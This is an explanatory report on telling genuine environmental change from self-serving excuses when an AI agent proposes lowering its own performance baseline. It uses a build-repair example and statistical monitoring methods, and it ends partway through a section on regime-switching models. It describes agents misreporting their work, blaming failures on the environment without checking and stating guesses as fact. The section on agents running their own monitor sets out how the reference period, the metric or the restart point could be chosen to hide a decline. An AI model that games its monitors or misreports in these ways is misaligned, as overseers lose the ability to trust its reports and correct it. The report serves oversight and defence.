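# Telling Real Environmental Change from Excuses When an AI Agent Revises Its Own Performance Baseline

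## What counts as a baseline, a regime shift and a motivated revision

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out multi-step work, such as editing files, running commands and sending requests, often for hours without supervision. The person who assigned the work usually sees only a report at the end. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that this report is often all a developer reads before accepting the work. The overseer is the person or system that decides whether to accept the agent's account. To judge the results, the overseer needs a baseline, which is the level of performance the agent ought to reach.

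Sometimes that account includes a proposal to move the baseline, because the agent reports that conditions have changed and lower results are now normal. A baseline revision is any change to the expected level, whoever proposes it. Some revisions correct an outdated expectation, and some are excuses. No benchmark appears to directly score agents on which kind they produce, so much of the evidence comes from related fields: the statistics of change, studies of people who set their own targets, and tests of how coding agents explain their failures.

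This report uses one made-up case throughout. An agent repairs failing software builds. A build assembles source code and the outside packages it depends on into a working program. The agent succeeded on 120 of its first 150 jobs (80%), and the overseer adopted 80% as the baseline. It then succeeded on 31 of the next 50 jobs (62%). The agent reports that a package registry, the online store from which builds download their packages, changed its interface, and that 62% is the new normal.

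The agent's story is plausible. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar trouble with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work at the command line. External registries imposed rate limits, and packages went stale or vanished, which broke builds and tests. But the agent claims both that the registry changed and that 62% is what anyone should now expect, and the second claim could be false even if the first is true.

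### Why the results cannot settle it

Exam designers have long had this problem, since a low mark can mean a hard paper or a weak candidate. Their standard tool is item response theory, and *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) sets out its simplest form. With time added, so that both the agent and its surroundings can change from job to job, it reads:

P(yₜ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₜ − bₜ)))

Here yₜ is 1 if job t succeeds and 0 if it fails, θₜ is the agent's competence, and bₜ is the difficulty of the environment. The formula gives only the probability of success, so outcomes vary by chance even when competence and difficulty stay the same. This noise is sizable for AI agents. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a Claude model had a success rate of 70.2% on single runs but only 61.2% when three runs of the same task all had to succeed.

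Competence and difficulty appear in the formula only as a difference. That is the whole problem, and a few numbers show it. (The zero point of the scale is arbitrary.)

| Situation | θ | b | θ − b | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 150 jobs | 1.39 | 0.00 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Registry made builds harder | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 62% |
| Agent got worse | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 62% |
| Half of each | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 62% |

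The last three rows predict exactly the same results, so another five thousand jobs would give a very precise estimate of the 0.49 but would not help determine which of those rows is true.

Exam designers can separate ability from difficulty because many candidates take the same exam. They still have to fix the scale by convention. *AUDITA* (2026), which compares humans with AI models on questions about audio, sets average ability to zero. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) adds that good estimates of difficulty need models of differing capability. A single agent working through a stream of new jobs has no shared exam and no other candidates to be compared with. The overseer therefore needs something that stays fixed while the rest changes, such as a frozen reference, which is an unchanged copy of an earlier agent that the overseer keeps and reruns under the new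 conditions.

The line between agent and environment also matters. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) treats performance as a joint product of the model, its harness (the software that gives the model its tools) and the resources available. In its tests, a 20-point gap between harnesses running the same model, GPT 5.4, closed under a longer time limit. The gap could therefore be attributed to the slower harness or to the tight limit. Here θ covers the model and its harness, while b covers the jobs, the packages and the time and memory that the operator allows. If the operator halves the time limit, that counts as a harder environment, and if a harness update slows the agent, that counts as a worse agent. Other divisions would work, provided the overseer settles on one before seeing the results.

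### Four explanations of the drop

The agent's own explanation for revising its baseline is that the environment changed. The usual vocabulary for such changes comes from economics. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) models growth in any quarter as an average that depends on the current regime, expansion or recession, plus random noise. A regime is a period in which the process that produces outcomes stays stable. A change-point is the moment when the distribution of a series of observations changes. In this report, a regime shift is a lasting change in the environment that alters what a competent agent can achieve.

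The word "lasting" matters because a drop in performance after a change can be temporary. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), agents worked through streams of tasks in environments that changed partway. When the changes came at shared points in the stream, average performance dropped and then recovered as the agents gained experience of the new conditions. Fifty builds run straight after a registry change might cover only the lowest part of such a drop.

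The words "a competent agent" matter even more. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took terminal tasks that agents could already solve and changed one thing in the environment, for example by making a directory read-only. They kept the instructions and the grader the same and checked that each task remained solvable. On one of their three task sets, the average pass rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. When the researchers told the agents what had changed, the agents recovered about 72% of the loss. Although the environment had changed, 53.4% would have been a poor new baseline, because most of the shortfall came from agents failing to work out what was different. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on websites. The model o4-mini went from completing 61.4% of checkpoints to 33.7% when a site silently began to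 require double clicks, while human testers completed every checkpoint in every condition. If an agent can accommodate the registry's new interface by changing one line, the new interface is not a regime shift.

The environment can also get harder because the mix of jobs changes, even if no single job gets harder. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, distinguishes a change in how inputs lead to outcomes from a change in the mix of inputs, and shows that detectors that track only an error rate cannot tell them apart. The build agent would face the second kind of change if a new customer sent older, messier projects. The 80% might still be right for the old type of job, and the overseer would need to reweight the baseline by job type instead of lowering it for every job.

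**The agent got worse.** Someone may have updated the model, edited its instructions or removed a tool. Notes that the agent kept from earlier jobs may now mislead it. Any of these can happen in the same week as a registry change, and the agent could then blame its decline on a change that was real but didn't cause it.

If the agent's true success rate is 80%, it should succeed on 40 of 50 jobs on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 2.83. Thirty-one successes is nine fewer than that, or about 3.2 standard deviations below the average. Chance alone would produce 31 or fewer successes in about one of every 400 such batches.

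That calculation somewhat overstates the evidence. The 80% is an estimate from 150 jobs, and allowing for its uncertainty reduces the gap to about 2.6 standard deviations. The formula also assumes that jobs fail independently, but a single broken package can make ten builds fail in an afternoon. And somebody chose to start counting at job 151, possibly after noticing the failures. An overseer who keeps checking a stable series will eventually see an alarming stretch. When nothing has changed, the expected number of observations before a detector gives such a false alarm is its average run length. Hamilton describes a school of thought that sees recessions this way, as strings of unusually bad shocks with no change in the underlying process. The same confusion is common in software. The AI company Anthropic describes teams that hear from users that an agent feels worse after a change, but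 can't tell real regressions from noise because they lack systematic tests.

Chance alone is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation for the drop. Ruling it out wouldn't favor the registry explanation over the explanation that the agent got worse, because we would expect the same 31 successes from either.

**The old baseline was wrong from the start.** The first 150 jobs may have been unusually easy, or the checker that marked them too lenient. Such errors can survive careful review. Terminal-Bench 2.0's tasks went through human review and attempts to exploit them before release, but Buchanan and colleagues still found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. More than half of the defective tasks had instructions that did not match the tests. One test required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions did not mention. In 43% of the defective tasks, packages, web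 services or web content had changed after release, so the audit found both bad original measurements and real drift. The repairs raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points, although the two weakest of the 19 agents did worse.

Those errors mostly made agents look worse than they were. To explain the build agent's drop, an error would have to make its earlier performance look better than it was, though even a modest one could explain much of the drop when combined with luck. Suppose the agent's true rate was 75.5% all along, the average over all 200 jobs. The first stretch was then 1.3 standard deviations above that rate by chance and the second 2.2 below, which is unusual but plausible. In that case nothing changed, and the correct baseline is lower than 80%, but 62% is still the wrong replacement.

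### True claims and motivated claims

An overseer might reasonably want to know whether the agent is making excuses. Finding out whether the registry broke the builds doesn't settle that, because the agent could blame the registry as an excuse and happen to be right, or blame it in good faith and be wrong.

"Motivated" seems to describe an inner state, and whether language models have such states is disputed. Defining the term by behaviour avoids the dispute. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) defined intention this way in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been just as content with some other action, had that action been guaranteed to bring the outcome about. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone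 if the money had been coming anyway. But he would still have lit the fire if the car was going to be destroyed regardless, so he did not intend to destroy it.

A motivated revision can be defined in the same way, as one the agent would not have proposed on the same evidence if its results had been flattering. "The same evidence" means the registry's change notices, the error messages and any other information about the environment except the agent's own score.

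A falling score is itself some evidence of a harder environment, so even an honest agent may believe the registry explanation more strongly after 31 successes than after 40. And no agent, honest or not, would propose 62% as the new normal after a run at 80%. The comparison therefore has to concern the underlying claim. If its score had held up, would the agent still have reported that the registry change makes builds harder, and given that claim about as much weight as the evidence supports? The opposite case provides another test. If the registry had become easier to use by as much as the agent now says it became harder, the formula above puts the success rate at about 91%. An agent that would keep its 80% baseline in that case and take credit for the surplus, but asks for a 62% baseline now, is revising its baseline only when that helps its record.

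All four combinations of true or false, motivated or not, are easy to construct for the build agent.

- *True and unmotivated.* The registry withdrew a service that many builds need, no workaround exists, and the agent would have reported this after a good week too.
- *True and motivated.* The facts are the same, but the agent had the notice in its logs and would have left it out of the report had the score stayed at 80%.
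- *False and unmotivated.* Error messages mention the registry, and the agent concludes that the registry changed. In fact an access key had expired on the operator's side. It would have drawn the same conclusion after a good week.
- *False and motivated.* A harness update broke the agent's way of reading error logs. The agent blames the registry, whose minor change affected no builds, and would not have mentioned it otherwise.

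The false but unmotivated case deserves more attention because coding agents often assert causes they have not established. Yang and colleagues examined 339 inaccurate or unsupported claims that agents had made to developers and later conceded. In 25 of these, the agent had presented a guess about a cause as fact. One agent blamed one audio component for an app's lack of sound, although nothing it had observed pointed to that component in particular. An agent can make a bad guess like this without a motive, and the study did not test for one.

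A missing check also does not make a claim false. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents extend software in stages and recorded how each stage ended. In 367 stages the agent's own last test failed. In 321 of these the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before, but it had run the same test on the starting code to check in only 23. Of all the stages that ended on a failing self-test, 45.2% passed the researchers' hidden tests of the new feature, so some of the unchecked excuses may well have been correct.

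The two questions need different evidence and lead to different decisions. To judge whether the registry made builds harder, the overseer should use records or measurements that the agent can neither write nor select, such as the registry's own change log or the failure rates of other teams' builds. The answer should determine the baseline. Whether the claim was motivated depends on what the agent would have reported under other results, and that answer should determine how far the overseer trusts the agent's next report. If the claim is true but motivated, the overseer should still accept the revision.

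### What each mistake costs

Suppose the overseer accepts 62% as the new baseline when the agent has in fact got worse. Thirty-one successes out of 50 now meet the baseline. Nine more builds fail in every 50 than before, but the alarm doesn't go off because it compares results with the new baseline, so the overseer gets no warning that accepting it was a mistake. If the agent gets worse again, the overseer will measure the decline from 62%.

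Refusing every revision also does harm, which is easier to overlook because refusal looks like rigour. If the registry really did make some builds impossible, the agent is blamed for failures that no agent could have avoided, and its operators may spend weeks repairing something that works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a broken dependency or an outdated test file can make correct work look defective, and advises ruling out faults in the checker and the environment before blaming the agent. If every revision had been refused, the points that agents regained through Terminal-Bench's repairs would still have been counted as agent failures.

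If reporting a change honestly never alters the overseer's verdict, an agent that learns from those verdicts gains nothing by reporting it. Agents already miss many changes. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), which tests whether agents notice that their environment has changed, they gave identical assessments before and after a real change in 36.3% of eligible episodes, and one model, GPT-6-Luna, did so in 65.6%. For agents like these, the more likely failure is that the registry changes and the report doesn't mention it.

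## Detecting that performance has changed

An overseer can catch changes that the agent fails to report by monitoring its results directly and deciding in advance what pattern of results will raise an alarm. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that medicine needs such monitoring. They cite a review finding that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Clinicians check these tools mostly by hand and at irregular intervals, so a decline in performance may harm patients before anyone notices. Dolin and colleagues call a monitoring method "statistically valid" if it comes with explicit guarantees about how often it will err. They also propose separate tests for changes in the incoming data and for drops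 in performance larger than a preset tolerance, since data can change without doing any harm.

Their argument covers predictive models, such as those that score a patient's risk. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) makes a similar case for language models, whose prompts, tools and underlying versions can all change after release.

The guarantees matter because monitoring involves checking repeatedly, and the one-in-400 figure for the build agent's last 50 jobs doesn't account for that. Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics that deals with repeated checks.

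### The CUSUM chart

Its standard tool is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The chart needs two success rates: the normal one, here 80%, and one bad enough to be worth catching, say 60%. After each job, the overseer works out how much more likely that result would be at 60% than at 80%, and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio:

- a success adds ln(0.60 / 0.80) = −0.288
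- a failure adds ln(0.40 / 0.20) = +0.693

These log-likelihood increments feed a running score S, which starts at zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ)

Here zₜ is the increment from job t. The chart raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold h.

The floor at zero prevents a good history from hiding a later decline. Without it, the agent's first 150 jobs would have pushed the sum down to about −13.7, and later failures would have had to cancel all of that before the sum could rise above zero. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) shows that the score always equals the largest total possible from starting the sum at some past job, or zero if every such total is negative. So nobody has to decide where the bad stretch began. This answers one objection to the one-in-400 figure, that somebody chose to start counting at job 151.

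In the build agent's last 50 jobs, 31 successes subtract 8.92 and 19 failures add 13.17, for a total of 4.25. Whether that triggers an alarm depends on the threshold h.

### False alarms against delay

A higher threshold h gives fewer false alarms. Wang and Xie prove that the average run length, the expected number of jobs before a false alarm, is at least eʰ. If nothing has changed, the running product of the likelihood ratios between 60% and 80% stays at 1 on average. A positive quantity that stays at 1 on average has a probability of at most e⁻ʰ of ever reaching eʰ. Each time the score leaves zero, it therefore has at most that chance of reaching h before it falls back. Each attempt takes at least one job, so the expected number of jobs before a false alarm is at least eʰ.

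The overseer needs a threshold of ln 50, or about 3.9, to guarantee 50 jobs, and about 6.9 to guarantee 1,000. The build agent's 4.25 would set off the alarm at the first threshold, but not at the second unless its failures came in tight clusters.

The guarantee is a loose one, though. If jobs are independent and the true rate is exactly 80%, the average run length can be worked out more precisely, and it comes to roughly 15 times the guaranteed figure:

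| Threshold h | Guaranteed run length | Approximate actual run length | Approximate delay at 62% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.9 | 50 jobs | 760 jobs | 46 jobs |
| 4.2 | 65 jobs | 1,000 jobs | 49 jobs |
| 6.9 | 1,000 jobs | 16,000 jobs | 81 jobs |

An overseer who wants one false alarm in 1,000 jobs could therefore set h near 4.2, and 4.25 would just exceed it. But that threshold depends on the 80% baseline being right. If the agent's true rate was 75.5% all along, the chart at 4.2 would give a false alarm about every 300 jobs or sooner. The verdict on this drop therefore depends on how much the overseer trusts the old baseline.

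The last column shows how much a higher threshold delays detection. At 62% success the score rises by 0.38 × 0.693 − 0.62 × 0.288 ≈ 0.085 per job on average, so it takes about 80 jobs to reach 6.9. About 31 of those builds would fail, compared with 16 at the agent's old success rate. Raising the threshold from 3.9 to 6.9 makes the guaranteed run length 20 times as long but less than doubles the delay, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the run length. Wang and Xie note that no other method has a shorter worst-case delay for the same run length, provided that both success rates are exactly right.

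Small declines are much harder to detect. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022) calculate in *Detecting A Single Change-point* that, for a test on a completed record, a change half as big takes roughly four times as much data to detect. Gradual declines are also slow to detect. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test on a question-answering model whose error risk drifted past the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, and a comparison method took until about step 530.

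A detection delay matters less when observations arrive quickly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM to single tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time, to detect when the model starts making things up. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it to signals from an agent's run, so that the system can return to a saved checkpoint before it delivers a bad answer. A build agent that finishes ten jobs a day, however, would need eight days to reach the stricter threshold.

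An average run length also puts no limit on how unevenly false alarms arrive, as *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) points out, and in a hospital many at once could overwhelm the staff. Run lengths for a CUSUM chart are roughly exponentially distributed, so a chart that averages 1,000 jobs between false alarms has about a one-in-ten chance of producing one in the first 100.

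### When nobody knows the new rate

CUSUM required the overseer to specify 60% in advance. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid this by tracking every possible length of time since the last change. They call this time the run length, which is different from a detector's average run length.

For each possible run length r, the method stores a probability and an estimate of the success rate based on the last r jobs alone. When a new result arrives, it calculates π, the probability that each estimate had given to that result. It then updates the probabilities:

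- the run continues: P(r + 1) = P(r) × π × (1 − H)
- the run ends: P(0) = the sum, over all r, of P(r) × π × H

Finally, it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the run-length posterior, a set of probabilities that the last change came one job ago, two jobs ago and so on. H is the hazard, the probability of a change at any given step. Adams and MacKay set H to 1/250 for daily returns on the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975.

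For the build agent, the Bayesian method can compare a run of 50 jobs, which would mean a change after job 150, with an unbroken run of 200. If every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible at the start of a run, the results favour the change by about four to one. The CUSUM score of 4.25 corresponds to about 70 to one. The CUSUM figure is higher because CUSUM compares exactly 60% with exactly 80%, while the Bayesian method estimates both rates from the data and gives some weight to new rates, such as 5% or 95%, that fit badly.

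The final answer depends on H as well as the four-to-one figure. With H at 1/250, the odds against a change at that particular job started at 249 to one, and the method has to add up the evidence over all the neighbouring jobs before a recent change becomes credible. H is therefore open to dispute. If an agent persuades its overseer that registries change every 50 jobs, each candidate change becomes about five times as likely before anyone looks at a result. The method is a good way to express uncertainty about whether and when something changed, but it gives no guarantee about false alarms if H or the starting assumptions are wrong.

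### E-detectors

A single number, the success rate, completely describes pass-or-fail results, but other measures of an agent's work, such as repair time or a quality score from 0 to 100, could have any distribution. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) shows that when a CUSUM chart assumes a normal distribution and the data do not follow it, the actual average run length can be much too high or much too low.

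Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, keep the guarantee without assuming a particular distribution. An e-detector is a running score M that is never negative. By definition, if nothing has changed, then whenever the overseer decides to stop, the expected value of M is no larger than the expected number of observations so far. The overseer raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. Since M is at least 1/α at the alarm, the expected number of observations before a false alarm is also at least 1/α.

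To build one, the overseer turns each observation into a multiplier L whose average, given everything seen so far, is at most 1 when nothing has changed. One version then updates the score like this:

Mₜ = Lₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1)

The build agent's CUSUM numbers already work in an e-detector. A failure multiplies the running value by 2 and a success multiplies it by 0.75 (the increments above are the logarithms of these). If the next job fails with probability q, the average multiplier is 0.75 + 1.25q, which is at most 1 whenever q is at most 20%. So q can vary from job to job and depend on earlier results, as long as it never exceeds 20%. An overseer who doesn't know how far performance might fall can run several e-detectors aimed at different failure rates and monitor their average, which is also an e-detector.

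Shin and colleagues used the method to look for an improvement in the scoring margin of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average before any change was −1 or worse. They set the threshold to guarantee an average of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten regular seasons, before a false alarm. The detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season.

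Methods that assume less take longer to detect a change. Wang and Xie believe that no such method can detect a change as quickly as a CUSUM chart with the correct distributions for before and after the change. For pass-or-fail results, the extra generality helps little, and the plain CUSUM chart is usually enough.

### Failures that come in clusters

These problems get worse when failures happen together. Suppose one broken package makes ten builds fail in an afternoon. Ten failures in a row add 6.93 to the CUSUM score, enough on their own to pass even the strict threshold of 6.9. If jobs failed independently 20% of the time, a given set of ten would all fail about once in ten million tries, but with a shared dependency it might happen every month.

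Engineers have known for decades that correlated data can cause problems for charts designed for independent data. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) cites many studies in which such charts led to seriously misleading conclusions. In simulations for *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024), an unadjusted detector always raised an alarm when the noise was correlated, which made it useless.

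E-detectors do not solve this by themselves. They allow results to depend on one another, but after a broken package causes one failure, the next build that needs the package is far more than 20% likely to fail, which breaks the condition behind the guarantee. A regime shift has to last, so an afternoon's outage is no reason to lower the baseline, even though the alarm is arguably correct because conditions did change for that afternoon.

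The usual remedies are to raise the threshold to match the larger swings that correlated data produce, or to model the correlation and run the chart on the residuals. With builds, it may be simpler to count incidents instead of individual failures. Ten failures with one cause would then add 0.69 to the score instead of 6.93. Someone has to decide which failures share a cause, and that person should not rely on the agent's account of them.

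### When the agent runs the monitor

The guarantees of a change-detection test hold only if someone fixes the reference period, the metric and the starting point before seeing the results. An agent that assesses itself may control all three. It could also have reasons to avoid an alarm, so that a decline goes unnoticed, or to trigger one, so that a claim about changed conditions looks well supported.

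The choice of **reference period** can hide a real decline or cause a false alarm. If the agent reports its average over all 200 jobs, 75.5%, as its normal level, each failure is less surprising and adds less to the score. The last 50 jobs then score about 2.2 instead of 4.25, well below both thresholds. If the agent wants an alarm, it can instead offer its best stretch, at 90%, as the reference for a chart designed to detect a fall to 70%. A steady success rate of 80% would then raise the score by about 0.02 per job on average, eventually triggering an alarm even though nothing has changed. Moving the reference period along with the results doesn't solve the problem. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found that fixed baselines flag legitimate learning, while moving ones miss a decline that is slow enough.

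The consistency of a model's replies can be measured without knowing the right answers, but a monitor that relies on this metric can miss an early fall in accuracy. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini in 30 dialogues of 100 turns each and found that its accuracy fell early. Consistency rose between turns 6 and 15, while accuracy was falling, and then dropped slowly, from 0.79 to 0.64 overall. None of the study's detection tests met its criteria for a useful warning.

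An agent that can choose among metrics after the fact has a further advantage. Run 20 independent charts, each with an average of 1,000 jobs between false alarms, and the first false alarm from any of them will come after about 50 jobs. An agent that reports only that chart presents a one-in-50 event as one in 1,000. (Dolin and colleagues recommend corrections for running many monitors at once, but these need a full list of the monitors.)

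The monitor's starting point affects how long an alarm takes. At the stricter threshold of 6.9, an overseer who has been running the chart since job 151 needs about 31 more jobs at 62% success to get an alarm. If the agent restarts the monitor at job 201, perhaps because it has just updated its harness, the score resets to zero and the wait returns to about 80 jobs. An agent that restarts after every bad run might never trigger an alarm. None of these moves requires a false statement about any single job, so an overseer who checks only whether the agent reported its results accurately would not catch them.

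### What an alarm leaves open

Even a perfectly run monitor cannot identify why performance changed. Its only input is the list of successes and failures, so a harder registry and a worse agent set off the same alarm. In the basketball example, the obvious explanation for the Cavaliers' improvement was LeBron James's return in 2014, but that explanation came from knowledge of basketball, not from the margins.

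If the agent's model comes from a commercial service, it may have changed without notice, even though the operator changed nothing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 commercial access points to language models every hour for more than four months, looking for shifts in the probabilities behind the models' outputs. Because there was no record of the true changes to check against, it used a very strict threshold, counting a shift only if it exceeded the recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. It still detected changes, and the researchers wrote to some of the providers to ask what had happened.

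Finding the cause of a change requires different evidence from detecting it, such as results from rerunning a frozen reference under the new conditions. The cause can be difficult to find even for a single failed run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites work in which attribution methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step only 14.2% of the time.

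According to Xie, an alarm might trigger recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review, or the suspension of a feature. The build agent is asking for recalibration, the only one of these responses that would lower the standard. The alarm gives the overseer no reason to prefer it to the others.

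## Dating the change and estimating the new regime

The build agent's request gives a date for the change, after job 150, and a new success rate, 62%, both of which an overseer can check. A CUSUM alarm establishes neither, because it comes some time after the change and compares two rates the overseer chose beforehand. Economists have studied both problems for decades, because a forecaster who misses a change in the economy keeps relying on outdated figures. Under their methods, the same results can be strong or weak evidence of a change, depending on how someone chose the date.

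### A date fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the basic test in 1960. An analyst who already knows when a change might have happened splits the record there, estimates the same quantity on each side, and works out whether chance could plausibly produce the gap. One version uses the Wald statistic, which for success rates is:

W = (p₁ − p₂)² / (V₁ + V₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the date, and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of those two estimates. For the build agent, the squared difference between the rates is 0.18² = 0.0324. Estimating each variance from its own stretch of jobs gives a denominator of 0.00578 and a W of 5.6. Estimating both from the overall rate of 75.5% gives a denominator of 0.00493 and a W of 6.6.

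If nothing has changed and both stretches are long, W exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. It would reach 5.6 to 6.6 in only 1% to 2% of such records, so the drop after job 150 looks like a real change.

This reasoning fails if anyone used the results to choose job 150. Hansen (1992) warns that an analyst who plots the data first and then picks a likely-looking date may find a break where none occurred. The analyst can instead take the date from a known event, but must be able to argue that they chose the event independently of the results. Hansen's example is the oil shock of 1974. Economists connect it with a slowdown because a slowdown followed, so they can't use Chow's test on the same output figures to find out whether the shock mattered. An arbitrary date, such as the midpoint of the record, avoids this problem but can easily miss a change. If 80 of the build agent's first 100 jobs succeeded,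 a split at job 100 would give a W of only 2.2.

The build agent took its date from the registry's change log, but it may have opened the log after its builds began to fail and looked for an entry at about the right time. Suppose the log lists five changes during the 200 jobs. The simplest correction for choosing among five dates is to require a result that chance would produce 1% of the time instead of 5%, which raises the threshold from 3.84 to 6.63. The agent's W is just below that. The 3.84 threshold would be right if the registry had announced the change beforehand and the overseer had noted the date then.

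### Searching for the date

Often the analyst has no particular date to test. In 1960 the economist Richard Quandt proposed calculating the statistic for every possible date and using the largest value. Few people used his test for the next 30 years, because nobody knew how large that value tends to be when nothing has changed. Donald Andrews published the answer in 1993, and economists now call the method the Quandt-Andrews test.

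Dates close to either end leave too few observations on one side, so analysts usually exclude the first and last 15% of the record. In the build agent's case, that leaves 141 candidate dates, from job 30 to job 170. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, a correction to his original tables, gives the thresholds for the search:

| Source of the date | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
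| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed in advance | 2.71 | 3.84 | 6.63 |
| Searched, leaving out 15% at each end | 7.12 | 8.68 | 12.16 |

An agent that chose its date after seeing the failures has in effect carried out this search, so its test statistic must reach 8.68. The build agent's statistic of 5.6 to 6.6 is below even the 10% threshold. If the success rate had not changed, a value that large would still appear somewhere in the record about 12% to 18% of the time.

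The overseer should still run the whole search, because another date may fit better than the agent's. Suppose eight of the ten jobs after job 150 succeeded. The agent's success rate would then be 80% on its first 160 jobs and 57.5% on its last 40. W for a break after job 160 would be between 7.1 and 8.8. At the top of that range the change is significant even after a search, but it comes ten jobs after the registry change that supposedly caused it.

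The thresholds assume a long record, and in short records the search raises too many false alarms. Hansen's lecture slides *Structural Breaks* (2012) test a forecasting model of US economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. According to the standard tables, a statistic as large as the one Hansen found would occur 0.8% of the time if nothing had changed. When Hansen simulated data with no break, it occurred 10.6% of the time. The build agent's overseer could run a similar check by shuffling the 200 results a few thousand times and recording the largest W each time. Shuffling breaks up clusters of failures, though, so it doesn't protect against a false alarm caused by a single broken package that makes builds fail all afternoon.

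The search also excludes the last 30 jobs, which may be the ones that matter most. *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) offers a test for recent stretches as short as one observation. It essentially compares the latest stretch with every earlier stretch of the same length. The build agent's first 150 jobs contain 141 overlapping runs of ten. If only four of those runs departed from the usual rate as far as the latest ten jobs do, the result is significant at about the 3% level. This comparison works better with clusters, because a new cluster stands out less in a record that already contains several.

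### How exact the date can be

Even when a change is real, the results may date it only roughly. The usual estimate is the date that leaves the least unexplained variation on its two sides. Hansen's slides give a formula from the econometrician Jushan Bai for the margin of error, which for independent results is:

margin = c × σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of a single result, δ is the size of the drop, and c is 11.0 for a 95% interval. For the build agent, the margin is 11.0 × 0.179 / 0.0324, or about 61 jobs either way. If job 150 fits best, the results are compatible with a change anywhere from about job 89 to the end of the record. At ten jobs a day, a harness update four days before the registry change would be 40 jobs earlier, well within the margin.

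Running more jobs wouldn't narrow the interval. The formula doesn't include the length of the record, because only results close to the change help date it. A larger drop would make the interval much narrower. If the success rate had fallen to 40%, the margin would be about 12 jobs.

The margin may also be too small. The econometricians Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller argue that Bai's intervals miss the true date too often when the change is small or moderate. Hansen compares their method with Bai's by estimating when US economic growth became steadier. Bai's 90% interval covers three quarters of 1983, while Elliott and Müller's runs from late 1980 to late 1993.

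### Several changes and the new rate

A single break poorly describes a temporary problem. Suppose the build agent succeeded on 15 of jobs 151 to 180 and on 16 of the last 20. The total is still 31 out of 50, but the proposed 62% would describe neither the period at 50% nor the later return to 80%.

Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. An analyst can look for all the dates together, or find one break, split the record there and test each part again. Searching for more breaks raises the risk of finding a false one by chance, because there are more possible positions to try. With at least 30 jobs in every segment, a record of 200 jobs allows 141 positions for one break but 6,216 for two. The thresholds must allow for this, and *Critical values for multiple structural change tests* (Bai and Perron, 2003) gives formulas for calculating them. In this example, the recovery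 has lasted only 20 jobs, too few for a 30-job segment, so the overseer would have to wait or use Andrews's end-of-sample test.

Once the overseer accepts a date for the change, the remaining task is to estimate the new rate. The agent's estimate of 62%, based on fifty jobs, has a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 75%. Including some jobs from before the break makes the estimate steadier but biases it toward the old rate. If the true rates are 80% and 62%, adding ten earlier jobs reduces the typical error only from 6.9 to 6.8 percentage points. Hansen recommends simply using the data after the break, since more complicated methods gain little. But if the agent placed the break at the start of an unlucky run, this method would make its new rate look lower than it is.

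### Regimes that can return

Break tests treat each change as lasting until the next one, but registries also have outages and recover. The economist James Hamilton introduced a model for conditions that come and go in 1989. In his Markov-switching model, the process is always in one of a few regimes that nobody observes directly. At each step it may move to another regime, with a probability that depends only on the regime it is in. (Statisticians call models with such unseen states hidden Markov models.)

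Suppose the build agent succeeds 80% of the time in a good regime and 60% in a bad one, and each regime has a 0.99 chance of continuing to the next job. A regime then lasts 100 jobs on average. Let B be the probability that the bad regime is in force. Hamilton's filter updates B in two steps:

- before each job: B′ = 0.99 × B + 0.01 × (1 − B)
- after a failure: B = 0.40 × B′ / (0.40 × B′ + 0.20 × (1 − B′))

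After a success, the second step uses 0.60 and 0.80 in place of 0.40 and 0.20.

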